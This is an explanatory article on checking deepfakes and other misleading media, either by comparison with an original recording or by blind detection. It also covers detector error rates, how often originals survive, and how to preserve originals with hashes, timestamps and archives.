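# Verifying synthetic media: comparison with an original and blind detection

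## Checking a file against its original and judging it alone

Synthetic media are images, video and sound that software has generated or altered to pass for recordings of real events. The best-known form is the deepfake, in which a machine-learning model makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. Journalists, courts and banks often need to know whether a file is what it appears to be, and they can check in two ways. Comparison means looking for the unedited recording behind the file and seeing what changed. Blind detection means examining the file on its own, by eye or with software, for traces that a generator or an editor left.

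Fact-checkers usually both compare a file with its original and examine it alone, and they publish the results side by side. The two methods fail for quite different reasons, and which of them can work depends on how the file was made misleading.

### Three kinds of misleading media

Some files are generated whole, as when someone types a description into a video generator and gets back a scene that no camera filmed. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, describe this as a move from tampering with evidence to fabricating events. Such a file has no original. Videos generated from a still picture, which many generators allow, are a partial exception because the still has a source, but the software invents everything after it.

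Other files begin as real recordings that someone then edits. In a face swap, the editor puts one person's face on another's body. A lip-sync edit changes mainly the mouth region to match a new soundtrack, which can be made by cloning the speaker's voice. The edit may also be a more traditional one, such as erasing a banner or thinning out a crowd. Each of these files had an original when it was edited, whether or not anyone can find it later.

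The remaining kind is a genuine recording that someone has posted without its context or with the wrong date, place or caption. In July 2026 CEDMO, the Central European Digital Media Observatory, listed a fact-check of videos that Cristiano Ronaldo's fans were passing off as footage of a huge World Cup crowd. The footage was older and came from Poland, and some copies also had a dubbed chorus singing Ronaldo's name, so those count as edited recordings too. Such overlaps will probably become normal. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect most media to become a mixture of captured and synthetic parts.

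Wholly generated files probably do not make up most of the problem, though they get most of the attention. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, used a vision-language model to sort 26,979 image posts from X (formerly Twitter) that had drawn corrections through the site's Community Notes. Fake images were about as common as manipulated ones, and genuine images with the wrong time, place, event or person attached were more common than either. These mismatched images dominated a second collection, from professional fact-checkers, but it predates the recent surge in AI pictures. The sorting is rough, since human reviewers accepted only about 79% of the model's labels in a test sample. Still, *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) also describes out-of-context images as the largest category of visual misinformation that fact-checkers handle. Blind detection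 does not help with these images, because a detector can correctly report that a photograph came from a camera when the post's claim about it is false.

### Originals and other references

The original is the earliest unedited recording from which someone made the suspect file. A reference is any trusted material that a checker compares with that file. The original is the best reference, but three other grades of material can stand in for it, and a checker can establish different things from each.

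A checker who has the original can find the exact frames and sounds that changed. VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation, did this with a video in which the politician Vico Sotto seemed to endorse an investment programme. Its staff went through the video frame by frame and saw that someone had altered the mouth movements and added an imitation of Sotto's voice.

Another recording of the same event is usually nearly as useful as the original file. In The Quint's *Clip of Rajnath Singh Saying RSS Provoked Muslims for Delhi Blast*, reporters at the Indian news site checked a clip of the defence minister against a news agency's footage and his own livestream. Two cameras never produce matching pixels, so checkers compare what the speaker said and in what order. They need the whole recording to show that a remark is missing. In Geo Fact Check's *Fact-check* (2026), the Pakistani checkers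 reviewed all 14 minutes of a speech by Emmanuel Macron before reporting that it contained no mention of Rafale fighter jets.

When nobody else filmed the event, or there was no event, a checker can still compare the suspect video with genuine videos of the person. In *MOTIF* (2026), software turns each video into numerical descriptors, measures how close the suspect video's descriptors are to those of the reference videos, and applies a threshold to the resulting similarity score, without any earlier training on that person. The idea goes back at least to *Identity-Driven DeepFake Detection* (2020), which tested whether the face belonged to the right person. That test catches a face swap but would probably miss a lip-sync, where the face is the right one. Newer methods model how a particular speaker's expressions follow their speech, and *ExposeAnyone* (2026) reports an average score of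 94% (guessing gets 50%) on videos from OpenAI's Sora 2 generator, where earlier detectors failed. *Referee* (2025) also found that comparing with references generalises better than looking for artifacts. However, a similarity score measures how typical a video is of the person, not whether they spoke those words on that day, so a genuine speech with one sentence cut out would probably pass.

The last grade of reference is the generator's own record. A company that keeps a fingerprint (a short code computed from the file) of everything its software produces can look up a suspect file and confirm that its software made it. This can identify a wholly generated file, which has no original to find, but only if the generator's owner keeps such records. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches, because different files sometimes share a code. A company may also have a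 classifier, which analyses the file without looking it up in a record. The classifier from ElevenLabs, which sells voice-generation software, estimated a 72% probability that the company's product had made the audio in the Rajnath Singh clip. It used only the sound, so the figure was a blind detector's estimate.

### What makes each test hard

A blind detector, whether a program or a person, decides from the file alone whether it looks like a camera's output or a generator's. People look for oddities. Alam (2025), in *Fact Check*, treated mispronounced Hindi words as the biggest red flag in a clip of India's president, Droupadi Murmu. Developers train programs on large numbers of genuine and fake files, and the programs learn whatever statistical traces separate the two sets.

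Those traces differ from one generator to another. Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, trained a small network on videos from one face-swapping program, and it then told such videos from genuine ones with about 94% accuracy. When they trained it on four other kinds of fake instead, it recognised only 18% of that program's videos. A detector may therefore miss fakes from a new generator, and better generators leave fewer traces to find. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested AI models as judges of AI-made faces and found that detection became harder with each generation of image generator, with performance falling to 50.4% on pictures from Google's Gemini 3.

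Camera processing is becoming more like image generation. As von Stryk and Keuper (2026) point out in *LAION-Mobile*, phones now merge several exposures and remove noise with learned models. A genuine photo may therefore carry some of the traces that set off a detector. It is unclear how far this has gone, because almost none of their million photos came from phones released after 2020.

Comparison hardly depends on the quality of the generator, because even a flawless lip-sync fits the mouth to words that are not in the original. But innocent handling changes files too. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, and that an app's compression shifts a typical pixel by 4 levels while a repainted mouth shifts its pixels by 40. Subtracting one frame from the other makes the mouth stand out. If heavier compression shifts every pixel by about 30, the mouth mostly disappears into the noise. If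 the copy has been cropped or resized, the checker must line the frames up before subtracting, and shrinking a picture can destroy a small edit. A changed sentence remains detectable after nearly all of this handling, because a listener can hear it even in a terrible copy, but a changed digit on a distant sign may not.

Poor copies also hurt blind detection. VERA Files sent analysts two copies of one disputed video, and the tools gave mostly inconclusive results on the worse copy. Developers of blind detectors also use comparison in their own work. *VRAG-DFD* (2026) had a model mark the altered regions of each fake by showing it the fake and the original together.

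### One clip through both tests

On 25 May 2026 a Facebook user posted a video of India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, speaking beside the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. In it Jaishankar complains that the United States is hosting the leaders of the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical Indian youth movement, and asks President Trump to hand them over. The clip drew more than 128,000 views on X. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking organisation, checked it both against the original and on its own.

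For the comparison, its staff ran frames from the clip through reverse image search and found the event, a joint press conference the day before. Jaishankar's Facebook page and his ministry's YouTube channel both carried the footage. In it he opens with the talks he and Rubio had held that morning, whereas in the clip he opens by welcoming Rubio as a guest. The remarks about the party appear in neither government's transcript. Because a minister's own page may not be a neutral source on what he said, it helps that the State Department's transcript comes from another government and that The Wire, an Indian news site, separately reported Jaishankar raising visa restrictions. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Targets Indian Minister with False Remarks* (2026), India's PIB Fact Check unit also debunked the video.

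An audio engineer, Shaur Azher, then compared the soundtracks. The clip had almost no signal above 10 kHz, and its two stereo channels matched perfectly in the bass, while the original's channels came from two microphones picking up different sound. Azher thought no legitimate recording conditions could explain the lack of high frequencies. This seems too strong, because Azher also acknowledged that low-bitrate MP3 compression could cause it. An app that merges stereo into mono would produce identical channels, so a genuine copy of the speech might show both features, which makes them much weaker evidence than the missing words.

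The blind tests pointed the same way with less agreement:

- Five detectors in Deepfake-O-Meter, a University at Buffalo tool, put the probability of AI generation at 63.6%, 66.1%, 80.9%, 89.3% and 100%.
- A voice detector from the company Hiya labelled all three phrases that the checkers tried as likely deepfakes.
- A Northwestern University system ran 70 audio models, of which 52 gave the clip a better than even chance of being fake, and 22 visual models, of which only 8 did.

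The split between sound and picture is roughly what one would expect from a lip-sync, where most of each frame is real camera footage. Northwestern's two human analysts noticed strange-looking teeth but conceded that motion blur and the microphone could explain them. They added that a genuine statement of this importance would have had more news coverage, a sensible argument that relies on evidence outside the file. Without the footage and the transcripts, a checker would have had to weigh 52 audio models against 14 visual ones that leaned towards genuine.

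### Counting errors

Recall and false positive rate, two of the usual measures of a detector, depend on the threshold someone chooses for counting a file as fake. For example, a hypothetical detector gives nine files scores from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more likely fake. The four fakes score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the five genuine files score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches three of the four fakes, a recall of 75%, and flags one of the five genuine files, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches every fake at the same false positive rate. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm and still misses one fake.

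AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the fake scores higher in all but one, where the fake has 0.4 and the genuine file 0.6. The AUC is therefore 19/20, or 95%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Recall means little without the false positive rate. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, report that people caught 52.6% of AI-generated public-speaking clips, and call this near chance. But people also recognised 76.0% of the real clips, so they wrongly flagged only 24% of them, whereas random guessing would flag the same share of real and generated clips. Viewers of these silent five-second clips therefore had some ability to tell them apart, but not enough to rely on.

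Thresholds are another source of error, because developers set them using whatever fakes they have available. Von Stryk and Keuper tested twelve image detectors on genuine phone photos. With thresholds fitted to an older type of generator, several detectors flagged 11% of the photos or fewer as fake. With thresholds refitted to current AI images, the same detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. On those current images, no detector caught more than 13.5% of fakes at a false positive rate of 5%. In a set of 10,000 pictures containing 100 fakes, a detector with those rates would catch 13 or 14 fakes and wrongly flag 495 genuine pictures.

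The equivalent measure for comparison is source recall, the share of searches that find the original when one exists. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a file is fake, because it may have missed the original.

### What comparison cannot show

Comparison shows that two files differ, but not which came first. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine recording can doctor a copy and present it as the original, so the checker has to establish the order from upload dates, independent archives or a source that both sides trust. Young and colleagues describe a related trick against blind detection, in which someone generates a similar synthetic photo from a real one, then uses a detector's correct flag on the synthetic photo to dispute the real one.

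A difference from the original may also be harmless. Broadcasters routinely trim, subtitle and recolour footage, so a person still has to judge whether a cut changed the meaning.

Comparing a file with its original also cannot show whether the scene was staged. If actors staged it, the original is an unedited recording of actors, and an honest copy will match it perfectly. Borenstein and colleagues class staged pictures as fake, alongside AI-generated and forged ones, but their model had particular trouble with them, with reviewers accepting fewer than 60% of its "staged" labels. Signed data about a file's origin does not help much either, since valid provenance does not prove that the content is true, as Young and colleagues stress. Finding out whether a scene was genuine takes witnesses, footage from before and after, or someone who knows the place.

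## Deciding whether an original is likely to exist

A checker should first decide whether a suspect file is likely to have an original, because a search will fail if none was ever made. Coverage is the share of suspect files whose original still exists. If coverage is 60%, comparison can settle at most 60% of suspect files, however good the software is.

Nobody seems to have measured coverage directly. But several groups have counted the methods people used to make the misleading pictures and videos that fact-checkers deal with, and those counts give a rough upper limit on coverage.

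### What each kind of fake leaves behind

The way someone made a file largely determines what its original would be and who would have it.

| How someone made the file | The original behind it | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Lip-sync | The speech or interview with its real sound | A broadcaster or the speaker's office |
| Face swap | The video of the other person's body | Whoever first posted that video, or only the forger |
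| Object edit | The photo before the edit | The photographer, a picture agency or the first poster |
| Cut | The full recording | A broadcaster, the organiser or someone else who filmed |
| Wrong date or place | The same footage with its true details | The first uploader |
| Animated still | The still, but nothing for the movement | The photographer or the first poster |
| Cloned voice over slides | None for the words | Nobody |
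| Wholly generated scene | None | Nobody, though the generator's owner may have a record |

Lip-syncs are probably the easiest of these to trace. A forger needs clear footage of a well-known person talking, and most such footage comes from press conferences and broadcasts that several organisations keep. Face swaps can be much harder, because the body and background may come from a video of a stranger that few people ever saw, or from footage of an actor that the forger filmed for the purpose. The person whose face appears in the fake can usually only deny that it is real.

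Re-dated footage is unusual because the checker doesn't need the original. Any copy posted before the supposed event disproves the caption, even if that copy is a repost.

Whether an original is likely to exist has to be decided separately for sound, since a video can have an original for its pictures and none for its words. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, reviewed 112 fact checks from the British charity Full Fact that mentioned possible AI involvement. In 21 of them, the suspected AI element was only the soundtrack of a video, usually a voice played over slides or muted real footage. Finding the original footage shows where the pictures came from, but does little to verify the words unless it shows the speaker at the moment they supposedly said them.

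### What fact-checks showed up to 2023

The main historical count comes from *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a two-year study by researchers at Google and several fact-checking organisations. They started with 135,838 English-language fact checks from 166 websites, collected up to November 2023. Each carried ClaimReview, a set of tags that publishers add to a page so that software can read the claim and the verdict.

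Eighty-three trained raters coded the fact checks. They first recorded whether the claim depended on a picture, video or sound. If it depended on an image and the fact check linked to a working copy of the post, they then coded what someone had done to the image. The raters had to accept the fact-checker's account rather than judge the image themselves, so they didn't count an AI image as AI unless the fact-checker had said it was. The researchers noticed several AI images that seemed to have been missed this way.

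About 80% of recent claims depended on media. Among images, false context was the most common manipulation throughout the period, followed by images containing a false claim as text, then altered or synthesised pictures. AI-generated images were a tiny part of that last group until 2023, but by the end of data collection they were nearly as common within it as ordinary photo edits.

In more than half of the false-context images, the misleading claim was written on the image itself. This matters for automatic matching of copies, because such a file differs from its original, though only by a caption that no viewer would take for part of the scene.

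Fact-checkers often reported using reverse image search, in which they give a search engine the picture and look for earlier copies. Nearly all who mentioned a search said it had succeeded. Dufour and colleagues suspected a "file-drawer effect", meaning that fact-checkers leave failed searches out of the published article. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues note that fact-checkers also often drop inconclusive investigations entirely before publication.

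The resulting bias could be very large. Suppose checkers search for the originals of 100 files and find 50. If they report 45 of the successful searches and only 5 of the failed ones, the success rate among reported searches will be 90%, when the real rate was 50%. Published fact checks are therefore poor evidence of how often originals can be found, though they are good evidence that some can be.

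### How the mix has changed since

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides a large count of X's Community Notes about images or videos up to January 2026, sorted using keywords and a vision-language model.

| | Images (66,135) | Videos (86,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Real media with a false caption | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

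The researchers checked 600 of the labels by hand and agreed with 87% to 95% of them, depending on the category. Based on the table, about 84% of the images and 85% of the videos once had an original. The current share is probably lower, because the table pools several years and AI-generated posts have been increasing, fastest among videos. The count also omits posts that had been deleted or whose authors X had suspended, and it is unclear whether this raises or lowers the result.

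The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which collects monthly figures from fact-checkers across Europe, has tracked AI content for longer. Its series began in March 2023, when AI content made up 5% of fact checks, or 47 of 1,006 (CEDMO, *EDMO Starts Monitoring Disinformation Generated by AI*, 2023). The share was 12% in October 2025 (EDMO, 2025) and 16% that December (EDMO, *AI-Generated Disinformation Is on the Rise*, 2026). It fell to about 11% in May 2026 and recovered to 15% in June. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) links the June rise to a fashion for AI videos of football fans, so a single month's figure may partly reflect what is popular at the time.

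These percentages understate the share among pictures and videos because EDMO's total includes purely written claims. If 80% of the claims involved media, as in the Google study, the June figure would be nearer 19%. The level seems similar in Britain. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* mentions over 750 pieces published in 2025, so the 112 AI-related checks would be under 15% of them even if all had appeared that year.

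ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) gives a much higher estimate. The image-verification site compiled it from 3,876 fact-checked claims between January and the start of June. Its labels include 1,124 cases of old or out-of-context media (50% of the total for these three categories), 880 AI-generated images, AI-generated videos and deepfakes (39%), and 243 other manipulated images and videos (11%). This sample probably overstates AI's share, since the site found its claims through searches that included the word "deepfake", and an AI model assigned the labels.

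If the 136 deepfake videos are counted as edits of real footage, about two-thirds of the ImageWhisperer cases would once have had an original. In the X data, the share is about 85%. The true share for fact-checked media may well lie between the two, but comparison with an original would cover fewer cases than that, because some of the originals no longer exist.

Out-of-context material still circulates. In EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), which covers September, three of the five most widespread false stories in Europe relied on misleading content with no mention of AI. One involved AI-generated content, and one involved a mixture of the two.

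### AI pictures that do have an earlier version

Dufour and colleagues found that fact-checkers were showing the unedited version of a manipulated picture less and less often, with a marked drop in 2023. They suggested that AI images partly explain the decline, because such images "do not have pre-existing versions" for a reverse image search to find.

This is true of a picture generated from a written description, which may have been the usual kind in 2023. It is wrong as a general rule and conflicts with the study's own definition, which covers images that AI generated "in whole or in part". If someone uploads a real photograph and has software add a weapon to a man's hand, there is still an original to find.

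In more recent data, a sizeable minority of AI cases began with real material. In the ImageWhisperer sample, 768 of 1,229 AI cases were fully generated, while 132 were AI edits and 107 were face swaps. The edits and face swaps make up roughly one AI case in five, before counting composites or any animated stills. Of Full Fact's 66 videos, 26 had suspected AI only in the pictures, and these were typically synthetic throughout. Another 19 had suspected AI in both picture and sound, and most of those used real footage as a template, typically with altered lips and a new voice.

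The label "AI" is also less certain than the counts suggest. Only 33 of Full Fact's 112 checks stated without qualification that AI was involved, and 13 more called it almost certain or close to that. A hidden watermark does not rule out an original. Google's SynthID, for example, marks files that Google's tools created or altered, so a file that tests positive may still be based on a real photograph.

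Searching can help even when a scene is wholly generated, because it may lead to the first post, where the creator called it a joke or named the software. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues counted 11 cases in which the account holder admitted using AI. Finding such a post can end the investigation as quickly as finding an original.

### From existing to findable

An original that once existed may be lost, stored on a private phone, or public but missing from every search engine. It helps to separate these cases because they have different remedies. Suppose that, of 100 suspect files, 75 once had an original, 65 of those originals survive, 45 are public, and a search finds 30. Coverage, the share of files with a surviving original, is 65%. Source recall, the share of surviving originals that the search finds, is 30 out of 65, or 46%. Better search tools might find some of the 15 public originals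 that the search missed. Someone would have to ask the owners for the 20 private ones, and the 10 lost originals can't be recovered.

There is little direct evidence on how fast originals disappear. Dufour and colleagues measured how quickly links to the misleading posts stopped working. Links failed fastest just after the fact check was published, then more slowly, then gradually faster again. The researchers expected the more harmful posts to vanish sooner because platforms remove them. Originals don't face removal for that reason, but they depend on the same accounts and platforms, so a checker who finds one should save a copy at once.

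The form of the suspect file also affects the odds of finding an original. Reverse search works well on photograph-like images but poorly on charts and text-heavy images, which have less distinctive detail and share elements with thousands of others. Screenshots include extra borders and buttons that can hinder the search, although these can also show which platform to check. The source is even harder to recover when someone has photographed a screen.

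### A short decision procedure

The steps below are a suggested order of work for a checker with limited time.

1. **Identify what the claim depends on.** It may be the words, the scene, or only the date. If it is the date, look for any earlier copy. If it is the words, look for the full recording of that occasion, and treat the pictures as a clue to which occasion it was.

2. **Look for signs of a camera.** A recognisable event is the best sign, especially one with microphones, a podium or part of a broadcaster's logo in view. Oddities confined to the mouth, or to one object in an otherwise ordinary scene, also suggest edited footage. The signs against are a creator's admission, or an event that would have left other records and didn't. Full Fact applied this to an image of a satellite supposedly brought down by an Iranian missile: there were no reports of such an attack, and the debris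 would probably have been detectable by companies and governments.

3. **Name the likely holder.** For a public speech, try the organiser, the broadcaster and the speaker's own channels. For a street scene, it is whoever posted first, or other people who were there. If the checker cannot name a plausible holder, the chance of finding the original is probably low, even if it exists.

4. **Search, then revise the estimate.** Suppose a checker thinks there is an 80% chance that an original survives, and runs a search that finds 60% of surviving originals. The search finds nothing. Out of 100 such files, it would miss 32 of the 80 originals and also come back empty for the 20 files without one, so the chance is now 32 out of 52, or 62%. Had the checker started at 20%, the same failure would have brought the chance down to 9%.

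Another attempt is worth making at 62% but usually not at 9%. It should cover different ground, such as asking the broadcaster, because another search engine that has indexed the same pages will usually fail too. Once the checker has tried each likely holder and the next attempt would take more effort than the answer is worth, they can reasonably stop and turn to other references or to the file itself. The published verdict should say "no original found" and list where the checker looked, which would also help build the missing record of failed searches.

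## Keeping originals so they can be checked later

A checker who finds an original should immediately save it in a way that lets a sceptical stranger confirm later that nobody has altered it. Anyone who films something that others may dispute, such as a broadcaster or a witness with a phone, should do the same. This takes little skill, but they have to do it before the dispute starts.

The fullest guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020; final version 2022), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It is meant for investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses, so parts of it are stricter than a newsroom needs, but the core steps require few resources.

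### Saving a file, step by step

Suppose that on 3 March a council posts a video of its mayor speaking about a hospital, and a local reporter thinks someone may misuse it. She would take these steps.

1. Get the best available copy. Platforms often re-encode uploads and strip out metadata (embedded details such as the recording time and location), so the video she downloads from the council's page is not the file that the camera made. She downloads it anyway, since the post may disappear, and then asks the council for the camera file. She keeps both exactly as they arrived.

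2. Record the address, the account and the time. OHCHR's minimum for court evidence is the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. The reporter also notes her own name, her computer's IP address and any false identity she used to view the page, and she checks that her computer's clock is right.

3. Compute a cryptographic hash of each file. She uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters.

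4. Get an independent timestamp. She sends the codes, but not the videos, to an outside service, which returns them with the time and a digital signature that only the service could have produced.

5. Store separate copies. OHCHR passes on the usual advice of three copies on two types of storage, with one copy somewhere else. She sets one aside as the evidentiary copy, which nobody edits, and makes a working copy for analysis.

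6. Log every access. The log records who had the file, when, and what they did with it. Lawyers call this the chain of custody.

The reporter's log might look like this by the summer:

| When | Who | What they did | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 18:40 | Reporter | Downloaded the posted video | Recorded and timestamped |
| 4 March, 10:05 | Reporter | Received the camera file from the council | Recorded and timestamped |
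| 4 March, 10:30 | Archivist | Stored three copies of each file | All match |
| 9 June, 14:10 | Archivist | Made a working copy of the camera file | Matches |
| 9 June, 16:30 | Video editor | Cropped and brightened the working copy | New code recorded |

On 9 June a clip appears in which the mayor promises to sell the hospital. The archivist recomputes the hash of the stored camera file and gets the same value as on 4 March, so the newspaper can compare the clip with a file that has not changed since then.

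If the people sharing the clip reply that the newspaper doctored its copy, the newspaper would have had to do so by 4 March, three months before anyone had seen the clip. The timestamp therefore helps to establish which file came first, which comparison alone can't do. Anyone who calls the clip the original has to explain where it was in March, although the timestamp doesn't strictly prove that the clip is newer.

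The reporter should also be careful about what she calls the posted video. OHCHR recommends "first copy found online" over "first copy online", because someone may have deleted an earlier post or emailed the file to others first.

### What a matching hash proves

With a good hash function, a tiny change to the input produces an unrelated code. The SHA-256 code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba. The code for "Hello", which differs by a single bit in the computer's memory, begins 185f8db3.

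There are 2^256 possible codes, or roughly 10^77. The best known way to find a second file with a given code is to try files until one matches. A machine that tried 10^24 files a second would need more than 10^45 years on average. So if the June code equals the March code, the file is bit-for-bit the same.

A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since it was hashed. The hash function processes bytes regardless of what they depict, so a deepfake's hash is as valid as any other file's. If the council had cut an awkward sentence before sending the camera file, the reporter's hash would still match and the timestamp would still be genuine. She would need someone else's recording of the speech to notice the cut.

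A hash mismatch also proves little, because almost any genuine copy sent through a messaging app will have been compressed and so will have a different hash. Checkers use perceptual hashes, which tolerate such changes, to find copies, but a perceptual match can't show that a file is unaltered.

Older hash functions such as SHA-1 are less safe. The writer Gwern notes that since 2017 it has been feasible to produce SHA-1 collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same code. The attacker has to construct both files, so a dishonest collector could prepare a genuine-looking video and an altered one together, timestamp their shared code, and swap them later. This method doesn't let a stranger forge a match for footage that an honest archive hashed years ago. An archive with old SHA-1 codes can hash everything again with SHA-256 and get new timestamps, but these only show that the files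 existed by the day they were rehashed.

Hashes also reveal files that have decayed as storage media gradually fail. OHCHR suggests regularly checking the hashes of a random sample of files, but a sample is less likely to catch rarer damage. If one file in 1,000 is damaged, a random sample of 1,000 files has about a 63% chance of including a damaged one, and a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. If only one in 10,000 is damaged, the smaller sample will probably miss it. An archive should occasionally check every file, and when one copy fails, the archive can use the hash to find another that is still good.

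### Why the timestamp must come from outside

Someone who can alter a file can usually also alter the hash stored beside it. An outside timestamp prevents this, because the person would have to persuade another organisation to backdate its signature.

Bellingcat, a group known for open-source investigations, has built timestamping into its archiving software. According to the documentation for its *timestamping_enricher*, the software joins the hashes of the saved files into one text and has several timestamp authorities sign it. Using several is sensible because one may close or lose control of its signing key. Anyone checking a file later will need the joined text as well as the file.

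OpenTimestamps uses the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger held by thousands of computers, so users don't have to trust any single company. It combines hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole collection and fits in one transaction. Checking one file out of a billion takes only about 30 intermediate hashes, because 2^30 is roughly a billion. In 2017 its developer, Peter Todd, timestamped files from the Internet Archive, the San Francisco non-profit that runs the Wayback Machine. He explains why in *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction*. A forger with help from a corrupt administrator could insert a fake old file, but it would lack the timestamp that its neighbours have.

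Todd also stresses that a timestamp is only evidence that a file existed by a certain date, not of when it was made. Anyone can timestamp a ten-year-old video today and present it as new, and timestamps won't expose this unless somebody timestamped an earlier copy. Cameras that sign a file at the moment of recording are meant to solve part of this problem.

### Who keeps originals

Much of the practice comes from the war in Syria, where people posted footage of killings to platforms that later removed it. The Berlin group Mnemonic began as the Syrian Archive in 2014. Its entry in the aid registry IATI (2026) lists over 30 million records from Syria, Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen and Iran, equal to more than 100 years of video. Mnemonic says it contributed to the case behind the French arrest warrants for Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, and three other senior officials. In Ukraine, the documentary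 organisation Docudays UA and the company Infoscope founded The War Archive in March 2022. It has since collected about 37 million media files, according to Ukrainian Photographers.

Smaller teams can use Bellingcat's software, which automates most of the reporter's steps. According to Bellingcat's *Auto Archiver*, a user lists web addresses in a spreadsheet, and the program saves the posts, videos and pages to a local disk or a cloud service and records the outcome in the spreadsheet. It also adds screenshots, hashes and timestamps. Bellingcat reports the scale of its use in the title of an announcement, *The Open Source Tool That Has Preserved 150,000 Pieces of Online Evidence*, which the research blog beSpacific reposted. The program saves the copy that a platform serves, so someone still has to take the first step of asking the owner for the camera file.

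Broadcasters hold many of the original videos used to make lip-sync fakes. Their archives are usually private, but some broadcasters share material. The International Council on Archives' *News from the ICA Section on Archives and Human Rights* (2025) reported that the European Broadcasting Union opened a Ukraine Archive of 30,000 verified stories to journalists in 2025. A finished news story is a good reference but usually not an original, because an editor has already cut it.

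The Internet Archive works at a far larger scale. According to Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA*, it passed one trillion archived web pages on 22 October 2025 and saves over a billion addresses a day. Anyone can enter an address and a date into the Wayback Machine and see the page as it stood then. This can show that a photo was already online before the event it supposedly depicts, or that a caption has changed. It is less reliable for video. The Auto Archiver falls back on the Wayback Machine when its own methods fail, but Bellingcat warns that the resulting snapshot may lack videos.

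Web archives also miss many pages. The Internet Archive cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. In its own analysis, the Internet Archive found that its Wayback Machine had preserved roughly 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's wider sample, so the rest are lost unless someone else kept a copy.

### How originals get lost

Platforms delete footage that breaks their rules, and videos of atrocities often do. In 2017 YouTube's automated software erased the channel of Al-Mutez Billah, a Syrian citizen journalist whose page had served as an archive of the war. The channel could not be restored because the Islamic State group had executed him three years earlier for his documentation work, according to The Star's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021). This problem seems to be common. *Authenticated Web Archives*,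 by the Stanford research group Starling Lab, notes that the original posters may be under arrest, locked out of their devices or dead by the time an investigation begins. Platforms also block automated crawlers, so archivists often can't copy everything in advance.

Some people respond by keeping their own copies. One Syrian, Turkmani, started downloading videos in bulk after noticing that YouTube had removed dozens showing massacres. According to TRT World's *40 thousand gigabytes*, he has filled dozens of hard drives with over 40,000 gigabytes, and friends and relatives helped him buy the drives. Such a collection may hold the only surviving copy of a video, but it depends on one person's health and on ageing disks.

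When someone uploads a video and then deletes it from their phone, the best copy left is the platform's re-encoded version. That version has lost fine detail, which matters more for checking a small visual edit than for checking a speech. Any surviving creation date may refer to the platform's file instead of the camera's.

Other originals are held by people who don't want to share them. In 2013 Syrian regime gunmen filmed themselves massacring civilians in the Damascus neighbourhood of Tadamon. The video stayed on a pro-regime fighter's computer for years before researchers obtained it, according to Turning Point (2025). Owners also refuse for better reasons, such as a pending trial, a contract or a witness's safety. A checker can then ask the owner to publish only the file's hash, with a timestamp. This commits the owner to one exact file without revealing the footage, and lets them prove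 later that the released version is the same.

### News sites that block the Wayback Machine

Over the past year, news publishers have increasingly tried to keep the Wayback Machine off their sites. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, counted them by reading each site's robots.txt, a file that lists the automated crawlers the owner wants to keep out.

In January 2026, reporters searched a database of 1,167 news sites and found 241 that disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. About 80% of these belonged to one company, USA Today Co. By May the reporters had found 382, including 342 local US sites, according to *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026). Many of the local sites belong to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper publishers, so a few head offices made most of these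 decisions.

The rise from 241 to 382 overstates how fast blocking spread, because the May search was wider than the January one. Deck and Tameez added crawler names and found some of the new sites by checking files by hand.

It is also unclear how much archiving the blocking prevents. A crawler can ignore a robots.txt file, and Fines Schlumberger notes that in 2017 the Archive stopped relying on that file alone to decide what it keeps. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told Nieman Lab that it doesn't use some of the crawler names publishers have been blocking. One of these is "ia_archiverbot", and another widely quoted count, of 23 major news sites, in WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), is based on blocks of that name. Such counts are a better measure of how many publishers want to keep the Archive out than of how many pages have been lost.

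Some publishers do more than ask crawlers to stay away. The New York Times confirmed that it is "hard blocking" the Internet Archive's crawlers, presumably by having its servers refuse them. The Guardian lets the crawler in, but its articles are filtered out of the Wayback Machine's public interface. Checkers can't use the Guardian's filtered articles, but copies may survive.

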